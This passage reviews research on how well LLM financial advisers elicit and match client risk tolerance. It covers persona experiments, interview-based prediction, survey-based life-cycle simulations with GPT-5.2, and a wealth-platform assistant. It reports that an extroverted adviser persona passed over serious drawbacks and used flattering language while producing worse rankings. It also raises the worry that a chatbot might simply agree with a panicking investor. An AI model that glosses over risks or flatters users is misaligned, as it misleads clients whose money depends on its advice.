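The model was right about the risk-taking investor's preferences 53% of the time. Guessing would have been right half the time, so the model learned almost nothing about that investor. Some participants confused growth stocks with value stocks, or companies that depend on the economic cycle with those that don't. The model also sometimes invented preferences, especially when participants were unsure or contradicted themselves. These errors mainly concerned types of company, so the 53% doesn't show that the model mistook a risk-taking client for a cautious one.

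Next, the participants discussed four companies with the model and ranked them as investments for the investor they were playing. Takayanagi and colleagues compared these rankings with an expert's, using a correlation that is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. The average correlation was 0.11 when the model knew nothing about the investor and 0.31 when it had the preferences it had collected.

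That average combines participants whose model had identified more than half of their character's preferences, who scored 0.48, with the rest, who scored −0.23. Confident advice based on the wrong preferences therefore seems to have been worse than generic advice. But the evidence for harm is weak, because the averages imply that only about seven participants were in the unsuccessful group, and someone who misunderstood the story would probably answer the questions and rank the companies badly whatever the adviser said.

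Participants rated the personalised adviser higher for the information it provided, but not clearly higher for trust, usefulness or understanding their needs.

A second group compared an extroverted adviser with a conscientious one. Participants ranked the companies less well with the extroverted adviser (0.12 against 0.26) but were more willing to use it again (5.5 out of 7 against 4.9). Those whose preferences both advisers had identified also placed more emotional trust in the extroverted one. It used more positive language and tended to pass over serious drawbacks. The researchers don't report whether the gap in rankings was statistically significant, and with about 30 participants it could be due to chance. Even so, a company that tuned its chatbot to satisfy users couldn't be sure that the advice was improving.

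### Telling one client from another

A method measures a person's risk tolerance only if it can distinguish two people of the same age, wealth and experience who would accept different losses. A model can't do this by assuming a default attitude or by guessing from those three facts, even if its guesses are accurate on average. It can do so through conversation if the client reveals something about their attitude and the model uses it. The scripted clients in Bakshi and colleagues' study always explained themselves clearly, but real clients may not.

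In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) tested whether a model could use an interview to predict a person's choices outside finance. A DeepSeek model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, asking ten general questions and following up on their answers. GPT-5 read the transcripts and predicted how each person would answer 25 dilemmas about conflicting values. It was right 40.0% of the time, compared with 39.2% when it had no information about the person. Always choosing the most common answer would have been right 40.7% of the time.

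Follow-up questions tailored to the person worked no better than four fixed ones. Su and colleagues had another model audit the errors, and in 85% of them it found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. GPT-5 could in effect only predict what people in general would do. An investment adviser would ask about losses directly and might do much better, but the result suggests that a general chat about someone's life is a poor basis for deducing their risk tolerance.

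Models might also infer risk tolerance from a client's past decisions. In *Conv-FinRe*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) recorded ten people buying stocks in a 30-day simulation and estimated from their choices how much each disliked volatility and losses. They turned the records into artificial conversations, which seven models used to rank ten stocks for each person. Seeing the earlier conversation helped GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and a large Qwen3 model match the estimated preferences, with most of the improvement coming within the first ten decisions. It made two other models worse, apparently because they copied people's erratic choices.

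Choices alone don't reveal risk tolerance, though, because someone who buys Tesla may accept large losses or may just expect the price to rise. The conversations also included recommendations the researchers had calculated from each person's estimated preferences, so a model could improve by following those recommendations without learning anything about the person.

In April 2026, Ross and Lo wrote that conversations in which models actively gather information still needed research. To test whether such conversations reveal a person's risk tolerance, researchers could recruit people who match on age, wealth and experience but gave different answers to a detailed questionnaire about losses. Each person would then talk to a current model about their own savings. If the model's estimates of their risk tolerance differed in the same way as their questionnaire answers, both then and a few weeks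 later, the estimates would reflect something about the individual beyond age, wealth and experience.

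## What real users ask and what test profiles leave out

Researchers usually give a model an orderly list of facts about the client, including a stated risk tolerance. People who write their own requests often leave out their risk tolerance and many of the other facts. Choukhmane and colleagues collected what they believe is the first systematic evidence on such requests. They asked American adults to write to an AI financial adviser, had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash reply, and simulated the outcomes of following the advice for life.

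### Requests in people's own words

The researchers recruited people through the survey platform Prolific, and their sample broadly matched the US population in age, gender and income. They excluded responses that looked AI-written or were unusable, which left 952 people. Of these, 48% had used an AI tool for financial advice or information in the previous three months.

Each person wrote three messages. In the first, they described their situation to an AI tool that knew nothing about them. In the second, they asked how much to spend over the coming year, and in the third, they asked how to divide their savings between stocks and safer options. The first message averaged 43 words and the other two averaged 27 words each. In the first message, 65% of people gave at least one number and 34% gave a dollar amount.

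One 23-year-old wrote that they made $30,000 a year, spent little beyond food and gas, and wanted "slow gain" from investing in a "somewhat safe way". They didn't mention debts, existing savings or when they might need the money.

The table compares the topics people raised in any of their three messages with the topics in GPT-5.2's replies.

| Topic | People who mentioned it | Replies that mentioned it |
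|---|---|---|
| Budgeting | 59% | 96% |
| Types of investment | 58% | 95% |
| Income | 47% | 79% |
| Risk preference | 43% | 66% |
| Retirement | 40% | 70% |
| Savings | 20% | 76% |
| Liquidity (such as an emergency fund) | 6% | 83% |

In the full ranking of topics, debt and family fall between retirement and savings, so between 20% and 40% of people mentioned each. Job security, taxes and long-term planning (which includes words such as "horizon" and "timeline") fall between savings and liquidity, so between 6% and 20% mentioned each.

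These percentages are approximate because Choukhmane and colleagues counted keywords. "Safer" is a keyword for risk preference, and the instructions for the third message included "safer options", so a person who repeated the instructions would count as mentioning risk. But the keywords would miss somebody who wrote that they couldn't stand losing money, and the 23-year-old's income, because "making 30,000 a year" contains none of them. Many people who gave their age and mentioned retirement also indicated a time horizon without using the word.

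The largest gap is for liquidity. GPT-5.2 usually mentioned an emergency fund, even though hardly any users had asked about one. That is sensible general advice, but it doesn't establish whether the client already has a reserve.

People may also write less when they use a chatbot on their own. Survey participants were told to include any details that would help the AI tool give useful advice, and few chatbot users get that reminder.

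Many real users never ask for a portfolio. HEC Paris describes a study of more than 1.7 million stock-related queries to a large Chinese AI platform, which retail investors used to research listed companies and interpret corporate information. Blankespoor and colleagues found mostly the same kind of use in their American survey. Someone who asks about a company's profits and then buys its stock has taken on more risk, even though the chatbot never recommended how much of their portfolio to hold in stocks. Experiments based on portfolio requests can't measure this added risk.

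### What happens to people who follow the advice

To turn the requests into lifetimes of advice, Choukhmane and colleagues simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to 89. They repeated five steps for each year of a person's life:

1. The simulated person has an age, a job or no job, an income and some savings.
2. The researchers pick a survey request at random from someone of similar age, income and employment status, and replace the amounts in it with the simulated person's own.
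3. GPT-5.2 replies in at most 200 words.
4. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, converts the reply into amounts to spend, save and invest.
5. The researchers draw that year's investment returns and any changes in pay or employment at random, which gives the starting point for the next year.

They compared the results to the best choices in a life-cycle model with the same random events. The table shows the average share invested in stocks.

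| Age | Employed, following GPT-5.2 | Employed, optimum | Unemployed, following GPT-5.2 | Unemployed, optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–29 | 79% | 99% | 75% | 94% |
| 30–39 | 80% | 99% | 84% | 99% |
| 40–49 | 71% | 87% | 78% | 86% |
| 50–59 | 62% | 71% | 68% | 69% |
| 60–64 | 55% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

For people with jobs, the advice led to about 20 percentage points less in stocks than the optimum at the youngest ages and 6 points less just before retirement. It was still closer to the optimum than most respondents' actual holdings. A third of them held no stocks, and the rest had about 40% in stocks on average. Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results.

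From age 30, unemployed people who followed the advice held 4 to 7 percentage points more in stocks than employed people of the same age, although losing a job reduces a person's capacity for risk. This may be partly because they spent cash before selling stocks, which is what a cash reserve is for. The drop in their spending is harder to defend. When they lost their jobs, they cut spending by about half, roughly as much as their income fell, even when they had large savings. In the life-cycle model, spending hardly fell.

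Choukhmane and colleagues also estimated the level of risk aversion that best explains the advice, and found 5.2 for GPT-5.2 and 5.1 for Gemini. Under the Merton rule, with the 5% excess return and 18% volatility used earlier, a client with a risk aversion of 5.2 and no future income would hold about 30% in stocks.

### Why being closer to theory is not the same as suitability

The optimum in the comparison assumes that everyone has the same risk aversion. A respondent who holds no stocks because they hate losses would therefore count as moving closer to that optimum if they followed advice to hold 65% in stocks. The researchers asked respondents about their risk preferences but compared the advice by gender, financial literacy and experience with AI.

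The simulated people don't have a stable attitude to risk either. Each one sends a request written by a different respondent every year, so the same person can sound cautious at 40 and bold at 41. This works for studying average advice at each age, but it can't show whether someone with a particular risk tolerance would get suitable advice over time.

The life-cycle model also has no debts. When respondents mentioned debts, the researchers kept them in the requests so GPT-5.2 could respond to them, but the model's optimum can't be used to judge whether a client should have repaid a loan before investing.

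The conversion from words to dollars adds some uncertainty. In the researchers' example, GPT-5.2 told a 22-year-old who earns $29,480 and has no savings to start with a $1,000 emergency fund, build it up to three to six months of essential expenses, and repay any high-interest debt before investing. GPT-5 Mini converted this advice into $1,000 in safe assets and $5,633 in stocks, or 85% stocks.

But the reply also estimated essential expenses at 55% to 70% of pay. Setting aside three months of these expenses would take $4,100 to $5,200 and leave $1,500 to $2,600 for stocks, or 22% to 39% of the year's savings. If GPT-5 Mini often interpreted replies this way, the simulated stock shares for the youngest savers are too high. This overestimate would shrink with age, as an emergency fund becomes a smaller part of total savings.

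### How the wording of a request affects the portfolio

Women's requests led to an average of 3.5 percentage points less in stocks and other risky assets than men's. The difference between people with low and high financial literacy was 2.4 points. Experience with AI made no significant difference to the share in risky assets.

To find out why the gender gap arose, the researchers took the 83% of requests that didn't mention the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to each. With the same label, requests written by women led to a risky share 0.9 points lower than those written by men. Adding "I am a woman" rather than "I am a man" lowered the share by another 0.5 points, regardless of who wrote the request.

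Men were more likely to mention stocks and investment strategies, while women were more likely to mention debt and bank deposits. Safer advice may suit someone who mentions debt. But someone with little financial knowledge might write about savings accounts because they have never heard of index funds, not because they dislike risk.

These effects are much smaller than the effect of an explicit answer about risk. In the models that Bakshi and colleagues tested, each one-level difference in that answer changed the stock share by 19.5 to 28.5 points.

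Choukhmane and colleagues also wrote a much fuller request, which listed the person's age, employment, income, past earnings and balance in each of four types of asset. In it, they told GPT-5.2 to act as an adviser trained in portfolio theory. The spending advice improved, but the portfolios were broadly similar and implied a risk aversion of 4.7. The average stock share changed little, although the shares for individual people could have changed more. The request still did not include the person's risk tolerance, so GPT-5.2 had to assume one.

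### Investors who used an assistant with their own money

The simulation assumes that people do exactly what the model recommends. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) describes an experiment to test this. Participants divide a fixed pension balance among several investments and receive one recommendation from a general-purpose AI, which they can ignore. The analysis measures separately whether people change their portfolio, whether they move towards the recommendation, and how much of the recommended change they make. If someone with 80% in stocks is advised to hold 40% and makes half the change, they end up with 60%, and whether that portfolio suits them matters more to them than whether the recommended one does.

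*Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) studies an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini that an American wealth management platform introduced in November 2024. Baldinger linked real investors' questions and the assistant's answers to the investors' later trades and holdings. Gupta, who chairs Baldinger's doctoral committee, writes in *Your Portfolio on AI* (2026) that the data cover several years and all the accounts that investors had linked to the platform, including retirement accounts at other institutions.

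Because investors started using the assistant at different times, Baldinger used a *staggered difference-in-differences* design, which compares how adopters' portfolios changed with how other investors' portfolios changed over the same period. This removes the influence of permanent differences between investors and of events that affect everyone, such as a rising market. The design can't fully rule out that some people turned to the assistant because they had already decided to reorganise their investments.

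Investment in index funds rose by 7.6 percentage points relative to individual stocks. Baldinger had considered that the assistant could have less favourable effects, either encouraging stock picking by making companies easier to research or changing nothing by agreeing with whatever investors already believed, but neither effect dominated on average.

The portfolios also had a lower *return loss*, the expected return that an investor gives up through poor diversification at a given level of risk. It can be written as:

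**return loss = (Sharpe ratio of a diversified portfolio × volatility of the investor's portfolio) − expected excess return of the investor's portfolio**

Suppose an investor has half their money in cash and half in a few companies' stocks, which have an expected excess return of 5% and a volatility of 30%. The whole portfolio then has an expected excess return of 2.5% and a volatility of 15%. If a broad index fund also has an expected excess return of 5% but a volatility of 18%, its Sharpe ratio is 0.28. A mix of the fund and cash with a volatility of 15% could be expected to earn about 4.2% more than cash alone, so the investor's return loss is about 1.7 percentage points a year. Replacing the individual stocks with the index fund eliminates the loss and lowers the portfolio's volatility to 9%, without changing the stock share or the expected return.

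On average, adopting the assistant reduced the return loss by 0.43 percentage points a year, or about $260 on a $60,000 portfolio. The reduction was 1.01 points for less diversified portfolios.

Neither result uses the investor's risk tolerance. Investors may mention it in the linked conversations, but return loss, like the Sharpe ratio, doesn't measure whether the amount of risk suits them. Someone who hates losses, or who needs all the money next year, would still have a return loss of zero if they put everything in the index fund.

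Better diversification is still a benefit, and Baldinger's result is more encouraging than the early experiments in which chatbots favoured individual stocks and actively managed funds. Choukhmane and colleagues also found small holdings of individual stocks in their simulation, but under GPT-5 Mini's instructions, unspecified "stocks" generally counted as a diversified fund when the person owned none.

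People who connect their accounts to a wealth platform are probably more interested in investing than most chatbot users. They also already have a portfolio to improve, while many of the survey respondents owned no stocks.

### Which client facts the experiments supplied

The next table shows the client facts that models received in five of the main experiments. "Varied" means the fact differed between clients, so researchers could examine its effect. A dash means the experiment is not known to have included the fact.

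| Client fact | Winder and colleagues | Fieberg and colleagues, 32 models | Agliata and Hasso | Ross and Lo | Bakshi and colleagues, main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | Varied | Varied | Varied | Varied | Varied |
| Age | Varied | – | Varied | Varied | Varied |
| Income | – | – | Varied | Varied | Varied |
| Savings or wealth | Same for all | – | Same for all | Varied | Varied |
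| Debt | – | – | – | Varied | Only within net worth |
| Emergency savings | – | – | – | Only as liquid assets | – |
| Dependants | – | – | Varied | Varied | – |
| Time horizon | – | – | Varied | Varied | – |
| Existing holdings | – | – | – | – | – |
| Taxes | – | – | – | Partly | – |

All five experiments varied risk tolerance, but only Ross and Lo varied debt separately. None is known to have set aside part of the client's money as an emergency fund or described how the client's existing savings were invested. Ross and Lo's judges noted that the GPT-5.4 models' explanations referred to clients' tax situations more explicitly after a web search, but the researchers didn't report a separate effect of taxes on the share invested in stocks.

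Net worth is a poor substitute for a debt figure because it combines everything a client owns and owes. A household with $60,000 in financial assets and a net worth of $45,000 must owe at least $15,000. If the same household also owned a $300,000 house with a $200,000 mortgage, its net worth would be $145,000, and the model couldn't infer the household's $15,000 of credit card debt from its financial assets and net worth.

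Existing holdings can matter more than the money the client asks about. Suppose someone has $300,000 in a pension account, all in stocks, and asks how to invest another $20,000. If they follow a moderate-sounding recommendation to put 60% of the new money in stocks, 97.5% of their total investments will be in stocks. To reach 60% overall, they would have to put all the new money in bonds and also move $108,000 of the pension out of stocks.

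Taxes can make it expensive to switch to a good portfolio. If an investor bought individual stocks for $20,000 and they are now worth $50,000, selling them to buy an index fund would cost $6,300 in tax at the 21% rate that Choukhmane and colleagues assumed. Selling gradually, or using new savings to diversify, might be better. An experiment in which clients start with cash can't test whether a model considers these taxes.

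### Two clients with the same risk answer

Suppose two 40-year-olds each tell a chatbot that they have $60,000 in savings, want to retire at 65 and accept an average amount of risk. The chatbot recommends that each put 60%, or $36,000, in stocks.

The first client has a permanent public-sector job, no debts and another $18,000 in a bank account, enough for six months of essential spending. If stocks halved, this client would lose $18,000 but probably wouldn't have to sell anything. Such secure future earnings could even justify a higher share of stocks.

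The second client has a work contract that ends in four months, no other savings and $15,000 of credit card debt at 22% interest. This client also spends $3,000 a month on essentials. If stocks halved, the client would have $18,000 in stocks and $24,000 in bonds and cash. Subtracting the debt leaves $27,000, enough for nine months of essentials, and the loss could come just as the contract ends.

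A better plan for the second client is to repay the cards, which saves $3,300 a year in interest, and set aside $18,000 as a reserve. Putting 60% of the remaining $27,000 in stocks would match the client's answer about risk, but the amount would be $16,200 rather than $36,000. If stocks then lost half their value, the client would still have $36,900, enough for about twelve months.

These two people would have identical test profiles if the profiles listed only age, savings, retirement date and risk tolerance. The model would have to give them the same advice, and an experiment could record it as correctly matched to their tolerance. Researchers can detect the problem only if the profiles also include the debt, reserve and job security.

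A test's reply format can also exclude useful warnings. GPT-5.2 told the 22-year-old to repay high-interest debt before investing, although the request hadn't mentioned any debt. The second client could follow that advice even if the chatbot didn't know about the credit cards, but would have to recognise that it applied and work out the new amounts. Bakshi and colleagues' main test couldn't record such a warning because models could return only a percentage.

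### Incomplete, ambiguous and untrue answers

Invented profiles contain everything the experiment requires, and every fact in them is true. Real requests are often hard to interpret, even when people are honest. Choukhmane and colleagues had to write rules for inserting the simulated amounts into their respondents' messages. When a person mentioned only "savings", the researchers assumed this meant all of their wealth, and they generally assumed that two people earned a household income.

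A chatbot has to guess what a user leaves out or ask about it. Someone who writes "I have $20,000 in savings" may own nothing else, or may also have a much larger pension. Losing half of the savings would be a disaster in the first case and a minor setback in the second.

Risk tolerance can be ambiguous in the same way. Bakshi and colleagues point out that the question about willingness to take risk in the Survey of Consumer Finances refers to "you (and your [husband/wife/partner])", so one answer may describe a couple. If one partner would accept a 30% loss and the other would sell after 10%, an answer of "average risk" may suit neither of them.

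People may also leave out a gambling debt because they are embarrassed, or exaggerate their experience to get permission to buy a risky investment. To test how models handle this, researchers could remove the debt from a complete profile, or make two facts contradict each other, and record whether the model asks about the problem, states an assumption or simply recommends a portfolio. That would require more than one message. The main experiments with invented clients and the survey used a single request and reply, so they provide little evidence about mistakes that a follow-up question would have corrected.

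### Clients with several goals

Agliata and Hasso gave each client one goal, but many people save for several things at once. Suppose someone has $60,000, half for a house deposit in two years and half for retirement in thirty. They would accept large losses on the retirement money but none on the deposit.

If the client keeps the $30,000 deposit in cash and puts 90% of the $30,000 retirement money in stocks, they have $27,000 in stocks, or 45% of the total. If stocks halved, they could still pay the deposit and have $16,500 left. If they mentioned only retirement, a model might recommend 90% for the whole $60,000. The same fall would leave them with $33,000, and only $3,000 after paying the deposit.

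One number for risk tolerance can't express different attitudes to the deposit and the retirement savings, and a single recommended stock share may not show whether the model considered both. A model could reach 45% by combining a suitable portfolio for each sum or by choosing a vague middle figure. Researchers could test this by moving $10,000 from the deposit to the retirement savings. If the model combined two portfolios, its recommended stock share should rise to 60%.

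### Advice during a market fall

Suitability matters most when prices fall, because clients then find out whether they can afford and tolerate the losses. The simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues includes bad years for stocks and gives some evidence of what the models recommend afterwards.

Suppose a portfolio has 60% in stocks and 40% in safe assets, and stocks fall by 30%. Without any trades, the stock share drops to about 51%. In the life-cycle model, the investor would buy stocks to return to 60%, since their risk aversion and everything else relevant are unchanged. People who followed GPT-5.2's advice would stay at about 51%, because their stock shares moved almost exactly as much as they would have without rebalancing. Earlier research found that real households reversed about half of such changes.

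The advice therefore leaves a client with less risk after a fall and more after a rise, even if their tolerance stays the same. One likely reason, according to Choukhmane and colleagues, is that the replies usually cover where to put new savings rather than whether to move existing savings. The instructions for GPT-5 Mini contributed to this because they allowed transfers between investments only when a reply explicitly recommended them. However, the result was the same with the fuller request, which included a direct question about transfers.

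Only the balances in the simulated clients' requests reflected the fall, and each request went to a model with no memory of the previous year. A real client might write that they have lost $20,000, can't sleep and want to sell everything. Baldinger and Gupta both raise the possibility that a chatbot would simply agree, which would be particularly harmful here. The average shift towards index funds doesn't show how the assistant answers a frightened investor.

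A direct test could keep a client's starting finances, holdings and earlier risk answer the same, and vary what the client writes to the model after a 30% fall. In one version the client would express only fear, and in another they would also have lost their job. The model should respond to fear alone with a clarifying question, but a client who had lost their job and had no cash reserve might have to sell some stocks to pay the rent.
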